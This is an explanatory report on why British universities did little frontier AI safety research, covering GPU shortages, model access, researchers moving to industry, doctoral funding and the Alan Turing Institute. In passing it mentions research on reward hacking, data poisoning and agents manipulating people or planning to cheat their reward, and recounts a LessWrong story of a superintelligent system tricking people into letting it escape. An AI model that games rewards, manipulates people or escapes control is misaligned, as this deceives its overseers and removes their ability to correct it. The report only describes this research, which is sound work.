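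Some large projects used computers abroad. In 2020 researchers from Imperial and DeepMind introduced a way to use neural networks to solve the Schrödinger equation, which describes how molecules behave. The work took 850,000 GPU-hours on a German machine, JUWELS Booster. According to the UK government's review, no British public machine could have supported it. Commercial cloud computing cost too much and lacked fast enough connections between GPUs, and the industrial partners, including DeepMind, couldn't offer their internal computers.

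If the GPUs were about equally fast, the project would have occupied the whole of Baskerville for nearly six months. Britain had enough GPUs to finish the calculation eventually, but only by turning away all other users, so the obstacle was partly how GPU time was allocated. Foreign machines made up for some of this. One researcher told the review that European machines had provided six times as many GPU-hours as were available in Britain.

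### Inside a lab

According to the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report on its grant to David Krueger, the lab he was joining, Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, had about two GPUs per student, scattered over many small servers and workstations. Two GPUs are enough to train an image classifier or an agent for a simple game. But a student who needed sixteen could not easily combine their own two with those of seven colleagues, because the GPUs were in different machines.

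A student at the lab confirmed that the shortage restricted which experiments people could attempt and wasted time. This is one student's account, and it appears in a report by a funder explaining why it had paid for more equipment. The lab was one of the country's best-known machine learning groups, so there is little reason to think that most others had more computing power.

### Training a model the size of GPT-3

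The simplest way to estimate what these numbers allowed is to start from a real training run. BLOOM, a language model that French researchers trained on a public supercomputer, had 176 billion parameters, almost the same number as GPT-3. It took 384 A100s four months, or 1,536 GPU-months. If $n$ A100s worked just as efficiently, the time in months would be

$$t = \frac{384 \times 4}{n} = \frac{1536}{n}$$

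Starting from BLOOM avoids guessing how much of an A100's advertised speed a real training run achieves. GLM-130B gives a similar figure. Chinese academics and a start-up trained it on 768 A100s for over two months, which is at least as many GPU-months as BLOOM took. The figure for GPT-3 itself would differ somewhat, because the computation needed also depends on the amount of training text.

| Hardware | A100s | Time |
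|---|---|---|
| Meta in 2022 | 21,400 | 2 days |
| Leonardo | 14,000 | 3 days |
| Perlmutter | 6,000 | 8 days |
| A round 1,000, just above the review's count for Britain | 1,000 | 1.5 months |
| Those open to British AI researchers | 618 | 2.5 months |
| A well-equipped research group | 16 | 8 years |
| A Cambridge group's free allowance | 1.4 | Over 90 years |

The estimates in the first rows are too optimistic because GPUs spend more of their time waiting for one another when thousands are used together. The estimates in the British rows are too optimistic because the GPUs were in several cities, so they couldn't have worked as a single machine, and because no allowance is made for failed runs or preliminary experiments.

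Even the eight-year estimate assumes that the model would fit in the memory of 16 GPUs. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, note that BLOOM needs more than 350 GB of memory just to run. Training takes several times as much, because the program also has to store a gradient and other running totals for each weight. Sixteen of the larger A100s have 1,280 GB in total, so the group would probably need slower methods that keep part of the model outside the GPUs' memory.

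British groups could train smaller models. The amount of calculation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a model a hundredth of BLOOM's size, trained on the same text, would take 16 GPUs about a month. A British group could therefore study how small language models learn, but it couldn't check whether its findings held in a model the size of GPT-3.

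Most groups could not realistically rent the hardware instead. Heim and Anderljung, of the Oxford nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that training Google's PaLM in the cloud would cost $9 million to $23 million. Even the lower figure is about three times the five-year European grant that supported Marta Kwiatkowska's work on neural networks.

### Which research did the shortage prevent?

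Much of the British work needed very little computing power. The theorem on reward hacking needed none, the Oxford verifier of 2016 ran on a laptop, and the agents that learned the wrong goal played simple video games. In verification, each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so in the worst case, ten times as many GPUs would handle only about three more such neurons in the same time. Tighter bounds can help far more than extra hardware.

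Finished papers are an imperfect guide to how far the shortage limited the work, because researchers choose projects they can complete. The small experiments in British papers may be partly a result of the shortage. For example, the Oxford group's semantic entropy needs only one large language model, whereas an ensemble of them would have cost far too much to train.

Poisoning research gives a clearer example of work that was out of reach. Souly and colleagues had to train many models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to show that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs barely depends on the size of the dataset. By the BLOOM estimate, a group with 16 GPUs would need around half a year for one training run of that size. The Imperial researchers who studied poisoning in 2017 used small classifiers, which could not have revealed the pattern.

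The shortage doesn't explain why so few people in British departments worked on the theory of alignment, which needed almost no equipment. It also doesn't explain why verification researchers studied aircraft controllers rather than the goals of learning agents, since they could afford to study either. Heim and Anderljung suggest that academics may be more interested in theoretical questions than in building the largest systems. If so, funding restricted to GPUs would have changed less than funding that researchers could also spend on staff or data, which Heim and Anderljung asked the government to consider.

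### Access to models

Researchers can study a large model without training it, but they need somebody to give them access. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. Outsiders could send it text through an application programming interface (API), a connection that returns the model's output while the model stays on the company's computers. That is enough for some research and useless for the rest:

| Research | Computing needed by the university | Access needed |
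|---|---|---|
| Theory of rewards and incentives | Almost none | None |
| Verifying small networks | One machine | The researchers' own networks |
| Learning agents in simple games | A few GPUs | The researchers' own agents |
| Comparing a frontier model's answers | Little | An API |
| Explaining a large model's internal workings | Several GPUs at once | The weights, or a special service that shows internal activity |
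| Training a large language model | Hundreds of GPUs for months | Training data |

More GPUs would not have let a British interpretability group study GPT-3's internals, because OpenAI had not released the model's weights. By August 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a model of about the same size. Running BLOOM in its ordinary form took at least nine of Baskerville's 40 GB GPUs, spread over three servers. Buying a suitable machine outright cost more than $199,000. Researchers at a British university could therefore study a model the size of GPT-3 in the last few months of 2022, provided that they won time on a shared machine.

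Heim and Anderljung expected more developers to offer their models only through an API, to protect their business and prevent misuse. They feared that the gap in computing power between universities and companies would leave large models with less outside scrutiny. Since 2016, every AI system to set a new record for training computation had come from a private lab. They proposed that any new public computing fund should also host existing models behind an API so that outside researchers could test them. This would cost much less than training new models, but interpretability researchers would benefit only if the service gave them access to more than the models' answers.

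Companies and governments can also withdraw access. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models in June 2026. Researchers who have already downloaded a model's weights can keep working on it after such a ban.

### Public computing since 2023

Ghahramani's review recommended at least 3,000 leading AI chips by the summer of 2023. The government announced money for an AI Research Resource that year, according to UKRI. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, puts the first stage at £250 million, for Cambridge's Dawn and Bristol's Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI officially started in July 2025, two years after the review's target. In December 2026, Olson reported that it ranked 15th in the world.

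The older JADE 2 stopped running jobs in November 2024, according to the University of Sheffield's *JADE II (Tier 2 GPU cluster)* page. That was eight months before Isambard-AI's official start, but the gap was shorter in practice because researchers had been using many of the new chips through an early-access scheme since about the beginning of 2025. Baskerville's successor opened to early users at Birmingham in October 2026. The university expects it to be fully running from April 2027, according to its *Early access* notice.

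DSIT puts the AI Research Resource's capacity in 2025 at 21 AI exaflops, where one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The 2023 review put Leonardo's at 10, although the two figures may not count calculations of the same precision. Britain therefore went from a small fraction of Leonardo's AI capacity to perhaps twice as much. In its roadmap, the government plans to reach 420 AI exaflops by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. But it also expects demand for computing at the frontier of AI to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If that forecast is right, a twentyfold expansion would leave public researchers much further behind frontier developers than they were in 2025.

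Progress on a larger general-purpose supercomputer has been slower. In September 2024, UKRI described its exascale project, for a machine capable of at least one exaflop, as "paused, not cancelled". Under the 2025 roadmap, a national machine in Edinburgh was to receive up to £750 million and open in 2027. EPCC (2026) expects the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028.

Even if Britain has more GPUs, university safety groups may not get time on them. In its roadmap, DSIT promises dedicated computing to the AI Security Institute, a government body, and to the government's Sovereign AI Unit. It also directs public computing towards national research priorities, so university safety researchers have to compete with researchers in medicine, climate science and every other field that now trains neural networks.

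## What did universities lose when researchers left for industry?

Companies had more GPUs than universities and paid better. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told the House of Lords committee that produced *AI in the UK* (2018) that industry's high salaries, data, computing power and talented colleagues made it hard for other employers to recruit AI experts. It suggested letting some departments pay more than the usual university rates.

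Most people with a doctorate leave university research. Times Higher Education's *More UK PhD graduates looking overseas for jobs, study finds* reports that 22% of recent PhD graduates working in the UK, across all subjects, had university research posts. The number of AI researchers who left therefore shows little about how much universities lost, unless they left at an unusually high rate or were unusually hard to replace.

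### Two newspaper surveys

In 2017 the *Guardian* surveyed leading British universities and found companies offering AI researchers two to five times a university salary. Its most memorable case came from Maja Pantic of Imperial, whose doctoral student stopped turning up with a year of his studies left. He had gone to Apple. Research Professional News quotes Pantic asking a London seminar who would teach AI students "if all academics go to big companies". David Hogg of Leeds told the same seminar that he found it difficult to advise postdocs to turn such offers down. Pantic and Hogg were describing their own field at first hand, which is good evidence that people were leaving but doesn't show how many. (Pantic herself later worked for Samsung and Facebook while keeping her Imperial chair.)

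In 2018, the *Daily Telegraph* traced 150 people who had taken postgraduate degrees or held research posts at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, UCL or Oxford Brookes. Flood (2018) reports in *Telegraph: Is the UK facing an AI 'brain drain'?* that a third of the specialists who had left these universities worked for Silicon Valley firms, over 10% had moved to North American universities, and one in seven had joined British start-ups. Hellard adds in *Britain's tech talent is facing an AI brain drain* that almost a tenth were at smaller American companies.

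These are shares of the people who had left, so the survey can't show what proportion of researchers left. The sample was also small, and an employee of Google's DeepMind might count as working for a Silicon Valley firm without having moved out of London.

### What career records show

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracked careers through 786,118 AI papers published from 2000 to 2020. It assigned each author, year by year, to the institution named on most of that author's papers, so a move from a university to a company appears as a change of institution. After excluding anyone with less than five years of visible activity, or none since 2015, the study had 60,701 researchers. About 89% had stayed outside industry, 3% had always been in it, and 8% had moved into it.

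Papers by researchers who moved to industry averaged 4.2 citations, compared with 1.3 for papers by those who stayed in academia. Researchers who had recently published on deep learning were about 76% more likely than others to move in a given year. That figure fell to about 19% once Jurowetzki and his colleagues controlled for publication and citation records and professional contacts, so companies seem to have wanted prominent researchers at least as much as expertise in a particular subject. After moving, researchers ranked about five percentile points higher for citations than similar colleagues who had stayed. This advantage then shrank, and would have disappeared after roughly ten years.

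The 8% is probably too low. Many students who join a company straight after their doctorates have less than five years of publications, so they drop out of the sample. If an established researcher stops publishing on joining a company, no paper records the move, and the method counts them as having stayed. Professors with two employers are also hard to classify, and the method assigns them to whichever employer appears on most of their papers. Jurowetzki and colleagues also give no separate figure for Britain.

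Employment records solve some of these problems because they include people who have stopped publishing. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publications to US Census data on 42,000 AI researchers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, the share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay for the best-paid 1% in industry rose from $595,000 a year to $1.94 million, while pay for the best-paid 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000 (all in 2015 dollars). Top industry pay therefore went from about twice top university pay to about five times as much. The average researcher who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. Those who moved also wrote 65% fewer papers a year.

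The best evidence on cause comes from *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), which compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, so a supervisor who helped a student publish well also helped companies find that student.

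Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public lost about 1,000 AI papers a year because researchers moved to top firms. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures, about 2% of AI papers concern safety, and Britain contributes to about 4% of those. If the missing papers followed the same pattern, the loss would be around 20 safety papers a year worldwide, including about one from Britain. This estimate is very rough and probably understates the British loss, because companies recruited heavily from leading universities. Still, it suggests that the loss of supervisors mattered more than the loss of papers, since a supervisor with seven students on four-year doctorates trains about 17 researchers in a decade.

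### Who moved, and how completely

The largest single move from Oxford came in October 2014, when Google bought two small companies, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, for DeepMind. DeepMind hired all seven founders. Three of them were Oxford professors who kept part-time posts at the university, and Google gave money to their departments as part of the deal.

These moves bear on groups that did safety-related work:

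| Researcher | University group | Company | Type of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen Simonyan | Oxford, Visual Geometry Group | DeepMind, 2014 | Full departure |
| Andrew Zisserman | Oxford, Visual Geometry Group | DeepMind, 2014 | Joint post |
| Phil Blunsom | Oxford, computer science | DeepMind, 2014 | Joint post |
| Nando de Freitas | Oxford, computer science | DeepMind, 2014 | Joint post, later a full departure |
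| Zoubin Ghahramani | Cambridge, Machine Learning Group | Uber by 2018, Google by 2023 | Joint post |
| Tim Rocktäschel | UCL DARK Lab | Facebook, then DeepMind | Joint post |
| Pawan Kumar | Oxford, verification | DeepMind by 2024 | Full departure |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Oxford, OATML | DeepMind | Doctoral graduate |

Press reports tended to treat all of these as departures. Flood's two examples of academics lost to American companies were Ghahramani, who still had his Cambridge chair, and Neil Lawrence, whom Amazon had hired from Sheffield. Lawrence returned to academia in 2019, at Cambridge. Jakob Foerster worked at Facebook before starting his Oxford group in 2021.

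Returning to academia was harder for people who had stopped publishing. The Royal Society's *Dynamics of data science skills* (2019) describes a "one-way door" out of academia. Damon Wischik, a Cambridge lecturer, told the society that his six years in Silicon Valley were "completely wasted" for his academic career, though he suspected they were part of the reason Cambridge hired him. AI researchers at DeepMind or Facebook could usually publish, so returning was easier for them than for data scientists doing confidential work.

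### What happened to the research left behind?

The change is clearest in verification research at Oxford. Kumar's group shared third place in the 2021 competition and then stopped entering. Kumar and Rudy Bunel, who had led the paper on branch and bound, went to DeepMind. The timing suggests that these moves helped end Oxford's participation, although research groups also drop competition software when the student who maintains it graduates.

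Bunel and Kumar kept working on the subject at DeepMind, however, where they and two colleagues developed their 2024 training method with Alessandro De Palma and Imperial's Alessio Lomuscio. Lomuscio stayed at Imperial and founded a company, Safe Intelligence, to sell verification.

Research on uncertainty did well despite Ghahramani's move. His former student Yarin Gal had already taken the work to Oxford and built a larger group there. At Cambridge, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Carl Rasmussen and Adrian Weller were still in the same department, and Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales published Prior Networks in 2018. Cambridge could manage without much of Ghahramani's time because it had several other professors in related fields.

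Oxford's work on explaining image classifiers also continued without Simonyan, the first author of its paper on saliency maps. He left the year after the paper appeared, and Andrea Vedaldi and Ruth Fong published improvements in 2017 and 2019. Blunsom co-authored Oana-Maria Camburu's 2018 work on explanations in words four years into his joint post, so part-time professors still contributed to students' research.

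Cambridge's computer security group eventually lost Ilia Shumailov, who had led the work on sponge examples and data ordering, to DeepMind, and Ross Anderson died in 2024. Small groups like this one and Kumar's depended on one or two people, whereas the Bayesian researchers at Cambridge had colleagues who could take over their work.

### Did safety research end or move?

Nick Jennings, then Imperial's vice-provost for research, thought the departures damaged students, universities and eventually the companies themselves. He warned in Times Higher Education's *Warning over brain drain of European AI talent to industry* (2018) of a significant effect on the country's ability to train the next generation. The government had agreed to fund 200 extra doctoral places a year in AI, but each student needed a supervisor. Jérôme Pesenti, who had co-led the review that proposed the places, told the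 Lords committee that expansion would also require "faculty and fellows".

Safety researchers who moved to DeepMind could experiment on large models that universities couldn't train and often couldn't inspect. Farquhar, for example, moved there from Oxford, where he had worked on semantic entropy and on removing agents' incentives to manipulate people. In 2025, he led a DeepMind paper on a training method meant to stop agents from learning multi-step plans to cheat their reward. Oxford lost a potential supervisor, but it would be odd to count his move as a loss to safety research.

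Company employment can limit what researchers publish. Jurowetzki and colleagues open their paper with the case of Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team. Google dismissed her in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though the company maintained that it had accepted her resignation. A professor who wrote the same paper would not have needed a company's approval. This matters for safety because the public needs some researchers who can criticise frontier developers and do not work for them.

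Joint posts were supposed to offer the benefits of both universities and industry. Jennings wanted more of them, and the Royal Society recommended them as a way to share scarce people. Students could get internships, co-authors and some idea of what companies were working on. They did not necessarily get access to company computers, since even Imperial's joint chemistry project with DeepMind had to run on a German machine. A professor who spends most of the week at a company also has less time for students, and none of the career studies measures that. Researchers who depend on a company for part of their salary may hesitate to criticise it, so a joint post doesn't fully replace an independent one.

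### Professorships paid for by DeepMind

DeepMind also paid for chairs at British universities. Lawrence became the first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge in 2019. Michael Bronstein, previously at Imperial and Twitter, took the DeepMind chair at Oxford, and Marc Deisenroth took one at UCL. These posts and DeepMind's scholarships returned some teaching capacity to the universities.

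The chairs did little for frontier safety directly. Lawrence is known for Gaussian processes, Bronstein for neural networks that work on graphs and other geometric structures, and Deisenroth for methods that learn from small amounts of data. Not every appointment added a professor to the country's total, since Bronstein came partly from another British university and Deisenroth had worked at Imperial before UCL. The chairs helped general machine learning departments, and any benefit to alignment depended on what the new professors and their students chose to study.

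### Moves into government

From 2023 the government was also recruiting these researchers. That September its Frontier AI Taskforce named Gal as research director and brought in David Krueger to help plan its research. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. It recruited people from companies too, including Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind.

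The institute could test frontier models before their release, which no British university department could do routinely. Its staff didn't have to sell a product, so they avoided some of the conflicts of interest that come with a company job. But a government institute does not award doctorates, and its research has to serve the government's priorities.

Gal kept his Oxford group, which published the *Nature* study of semantic entropy while he was working with the institute. Krueger left Cambridge for another university when he returned to Montreal. His was probably the most important departure for frontier safety from any British department, but a study that counted only moves into industry would miss it.

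### Has the flow grown?

Akcigit and colleagues found that moves from universities to companies accelerated after 2017, mainly among young researchers joining large, long-established firms. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki and others found that substantial numbers of leading researchers had moved into industry over the previous decade. Their later work tended to be less novel and less influential.

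In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier quote a 2025 estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. If one in 1,000 of the more experienced group left each year, one in ten of the highly cited group would. Losing a tenth of them every year would be serious for a university that hopes to appoint them as lecturers.

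Most evidence about the years since ChatGPT's release in 2022 is about pay. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reports that technology companies in the United States were paying new graduates high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries. These salaries show how much the most sought-after people could earn, but not how many left. They are consistent with companies competing for researchers before universities can hire them as lecturers.

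The British government has responded with fellowships and grants. DSIT's written answer *Artificial Intelligence: Research* (2025) lists expanded fellowships for researchers already in the country and relocation packages for leading academics from abroad. In June 2026 AI labs at Oxford and UCL received £60 million (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*). At recent exchange rates, that would cover one year's pay, at 2019 levels, for about 40 researchers in the top 1% of American industry.

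## Did funding rules and academic incentives steer researchers away from frontier safety?

In February 2019 UKRI, which includes EPSRC, announced 16 centres for doctoral training in AI. Each centre admits a group of students every year and trains them together in a subject fixed in advance. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* gives the cost as £100 million of public money, £78 million from companies and other partners, and £23 million from the universities. The centres were to train about 1,000 students over eight years, at roughly £200,000 per student.

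| Theme | Centres | Lead universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and biology | 4 | UCL, Imperial, Leeds, Edinburgh |
| Environment | 2 | Cambridge, Exeter |
| Language and speech | 2 | Edinburgh, Sheffield |
| Safety, accountability and trust | 2 | King's College London, Bath |
| AI that interacts with people | 2 | Glasgow, Bristol |
| General methods and computing | 2 | UCL, Swansea |
| Music; electronics | 2 | Queen Mary; Southampton |

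None of the 16 centres' titles mentions alignment, general-purpose AI or systems more advanced than those of 2019. Cambridge's centre was about environmental risks, and Oxford did not lead a centre. In October 2019, the UK government's *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare* gave earlier cancer diagnosis and greener aviation and car industries as examples of what the students might achieve.

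### The Safe and Trusted AI centre

King's College London, with Imperial, ran the centre closest to the subject. It planned for about 65 students in five yearly groups (*King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019). At the programme's average cost per student, they would need about £6.5 million of public money, around six times what David Krueger's Cambridge lab was awarded in its three early grants. The University of Bath's centre promised at least 60 more students (*Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable, responsible and transparent AI*, 2019). A substantial share of the new places, about one in eight, was therefore at centres with safety or accountability in their titles.

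King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019) calls a system safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". That definition could cover a frontier model, but the examples of unsafe AI are autonomous vehicles and image recognition. The centre's choice of method narrowed the work further. According to the centre's *PhD programme*, students apply symbolic AI, in which a system's knowledge and rules are written in an explicit language. A delivery robot's plan might be a list of steps, and software can check that no step takes the robot down a closed road. The frontier models of the time were neural networks, and nobody can read such a list off a neural network's weights. King's justified the choice of symbolic AI by citing the two universities' existing strength in logic, planning and verification.

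The largest public investment with "safe" in its title mostly extended the research that departments already did, much as the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme did for robots and vehicles. But public funders also supported some alignment research. EPSRC paid for Lewis Hammond's studentship at Oxford, and one of its cyber security centres supported work on removing agents' incentives to manipulate people. A student interested in alignment could use public money to study it if a supervisor was willing, although no centre set out to recruit such students.

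UKRI later put another £117 million into AI doctoral centres, and the first students started in 2024. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes the one there as the country's first multidisciplinary doctoral programme focused solely on AI safety.

### Stipends and students from abroad

The minimum UKRI stipend was £15,009 in 2019–20 and £15,609 in 2021–22, according to the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Fee and Stipend Levels*. UKRI raised it to £17,668 in October 2022, 10% more than it had previously announced for that year.

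One of Yarin Gal's students at Oxford, who worked on forecasting AI progress, had a stipend of £15,000. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $41,869 for his last two years, to spend on things like office equipment and a cleaner. Adam Gleave, who assessed the application, guessed that $20,000 a year would add two to eight hours of productive work a week. Low stipends therefore reduced research time somewhat. They are less likely to have kept many people out of alignment in particular, since a medical imaging student got the same minimum stipend.

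Foreign students found it harder to get funding. Before 2021, students from the European Union who had not lived in Britain long enough could get their fees paid but no stipend. From the 2021–22 academic year, UKRI (2020) opened full studentships to students from any country, normally with a limit of 30% of each year's intake. It would pay fees only at the rate for British students, so unless the university waived the difference, the university, a partner or the student had to pay it. Meroño Peñuela (2021) advertised 12 funded places at the Safe and Trusted AI centre for September 2022. If UKRI paid for all 12, the standard limit allowed four students from abroad.

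Funding rules could make it hard for foreign students to take up doctoral places. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $250,000 to one such student, who hoped to work with Michael Osborne at Oxford. He had five offers, including ones from Oxford, Cambridge, UCL and Imperial, but as a foreigner he was ineligible for most doctoral funding. The remaining sources had early deadlines, and waiting for them would have delayed him by a year. At 2021–22 rates, four years of stipend and home fees came to about £80,000, or $110,000. The private grant was more than twice that, and overseas fees probably explain much of the difference.

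It is hard to say how many others gave up. Figures for all subjects in EdCentral's *Domestic students squeezed out as UKRI PhD support contracts* suggest that the new rules helped foreign students overall. The number of new UKRI-funded doctoral students fell from 6,835 in 2018–19 to 5,580 in 2021–22, but the number of foreign students among them rose from 2,020 to 2,160. Gleave also thought that most talented people found money somewhere, and that his fund's doctoral grants had usually let students start sooner without changing their careers.

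### Publishing as a proxy reward

Universities hire and promote researchers largely on their papers, because nobody can directly measure the long-term value of the work. A publication record is therefore a proxy reward, and people can optimise it too hard. A commenter on the forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that academics do this because they have to publish, choosing questions that current machine learning systems can answer and subproblems they can solve quickly, while leaving the core difficulties alone.

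The post itself argues the opposite, that publishing forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and gives them feedback they may never get working alone. It accepts that some researchers would chase publications for their own sake, but argues that this would still be an improvement on a field that could hardly tell whether it was making progress.

Neural network verification has an annual competition with points and rankings, and its usual target, local robustness, became popular partly because nobody could write down a better one. This closely resembles the commenter's complaint. But the papers on reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering all passed peer review in 2022, so reviewers weren't excluding the subject. Their feedback wasn't always tight, however. They missed the special case in which the second reward hacking theorem fails, and other researchers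 corrected the theorem only in 2026. The correction was possible because the original paper had stated the theorem precisely, which is a point in favour of publishing.

Another commenter doubted that well-defined problems were enough to attract academics. Mechanistic interpretability had been well defined for at least two years, he wrote, and most of the progress had come from Chris Olah and his colleagues at companies. (The post's author replied that two widely used methods for explaining individual answers, SHAP and LIME, came from universities.)

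### Two groups that misread each other

Krueger told Trazzi that machine learning researchers and people worried about extinction did not understand or appreciate each other's perspective. In the same interview, he discussed how much an AI system could work out about the world from very little data, a question on which people have very different intuitions. In a story familiar on the online forum LessWrong, a superintelligent system answers a single yes-or-no question a day, notices rounding errors in its hardware, works out from them what the outside world is like, and tricks people into letting it escape. People who tell the story argue that nobody knows how clever such a system could be, so it is safest to assume no limit. Many people object to that assumption. Krueger's intuition was against the story, but he thought the important thing was to test such intuitions by experiment.

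Gleave saw the divide between the two groups from the funding side. A large share of safety researchers had come to the field through effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and he regarded this as a failure to reach the much larger number of AI researchers outside it. The forum post describes how its writer at first felt "Pascal mugged" by arguments about extinction, meaning pushed into agreement by a small chance of an enormous loss.

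All three wanted more academics to work on safety, and they were describing their own experience. Their accounts are believable but can't show how many British professors had considered the arguments and rejected them, and how many had never come across them.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, a national institute, might have brought the two groups together. Five universities and EPSRC founded it in 2015 for data science, and it added AI to its remit in 2017, according to The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) puts the institute's core public funding at £15 million a year, which covered running costs and part of the research.

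Adrian Weller of Cambridge headed the Alan Turing Institute's work on safe and ethical AI. The University of Cambridge's page *Adrian Weller* lists explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and safety among his interests. AIhub's *AI UK* (2021) reports that his discussion of priorities for safe and ethical AI at the institute's 2021 conference started from a passage about public confidence, accountability and transparency. Much of this work is adjacent to frontier safety, and it suits a bank's loan model better than an agent that might deceive its developers.

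The Alan Turing Institute's strategy of March 2023 centred on three "grand challenges": defence and national security, the environment, and healthcare. The Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), complained that official advisers had not noticed large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines, and that recent AI strategies from the Turing, the University of Cambridge and the government barely mentioned them. In June 2023, Tony Blair and William Hague recommended winding down the Turing's functions because it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*.

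The Alan Turing Institute presented its strategy as a response to models such as ChatGPT, according to Research Professional News' *Plan responds to “dramatic” rise in computer power*. It had held a symposium on language models in February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023) reported around 350 delegates and praised the institute as very proactive. That September, The Alan Turing Institute (2023) told a House of Lords inquiry that AI researchers had been interested in language models for years before ChatGPT, and suggested giving academics early access to frontier models.

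The AI Council, a group of government advisers, also argued for a national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In its *Foundation models policy paper*, the Council called for infrastructure for open research and access to the most advanced systems for national security.

The institute's defence is good for 2023 but weak for earlier years, because GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, more than two and a half years before the symposium. Jean Innes, who became chief executive in July 2023, was later more candid. Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* reports her saying that an institute founded for data science had to modernise because AI had advanced so much. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) reports that UKRI found clear scientific excellence but was not yet satisfied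 with the institute's strategic alignment or value for money.

But being slow to take up language models is a different fault from neglecting alignment. Professors could study proxy rewards in a toy game without the Alan Turing Institute's help.

### Why were there so few alignment groups by 2022?

Some useful alignment research needed only a few GPUs or none, so computing costs can't explain why Krueger's group was almost the only one of its kind in a British department. The doctoral centres can't explain it either, because their first students started four-year doctorates in September 2019 and would not have been ready to lead a group by 2022, whatever they had studied.

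Student funding is a more plausible explanation, but Krueger had seven doctoral students less than two years after arriving, with help from private donors. Students could be found once there was someone to supervise them and a donor to cover gaps in funding. Without the donors, Krueger might have struggled, and a lecturer with fewer donor contacts probably would have.

Publication pressure can explain why an established researcher would rather improve a verification tool than start on a vague new subject. However, American academics have to publish too, and Berkeley still had a large alignment group. According to Gleave, Berkeley was an exception worldwide, so most of the gap in safety research was common to academia everywhere, and British funding rules can't explain that.

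The more likely explanation is that few established professors were interested in alignment and hardly anyone trained in it was senior enough for a lectureship. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants were free of the research councils' rules, yet researchers in British departments won only 3% of the money. Few may have applied, or many may have been rejected, but either way a new source of money did not produce alignment groups. Professors weren't necessarily hostile to the subject. Alessandro Abate and Michael Osborne both supervised alignment research at Oxford when students were already interested in it.

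The number of potential leaders was only starting to grow. Gleave wrote in 2021 that more senior safety researchers were finishing their doctorates and that many wanted university posts, though companies could pay them far more. He had also advised some prospective students to put the quality of a doctoral programme ahead of working on topics they thought important. This was sensible career advice, but it led some students to join labs where nobody worked on safety.

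Public funders could have helped sooner by paying for lectureships in alignment as well as doctoral places, though the results might have disappointed them. The commenter who wrote about mechanistic interpretability suspected that a university given money for a chair in the safety of advanced AI would spend it on its professors' existing work and describe that work as safety research in the press release.
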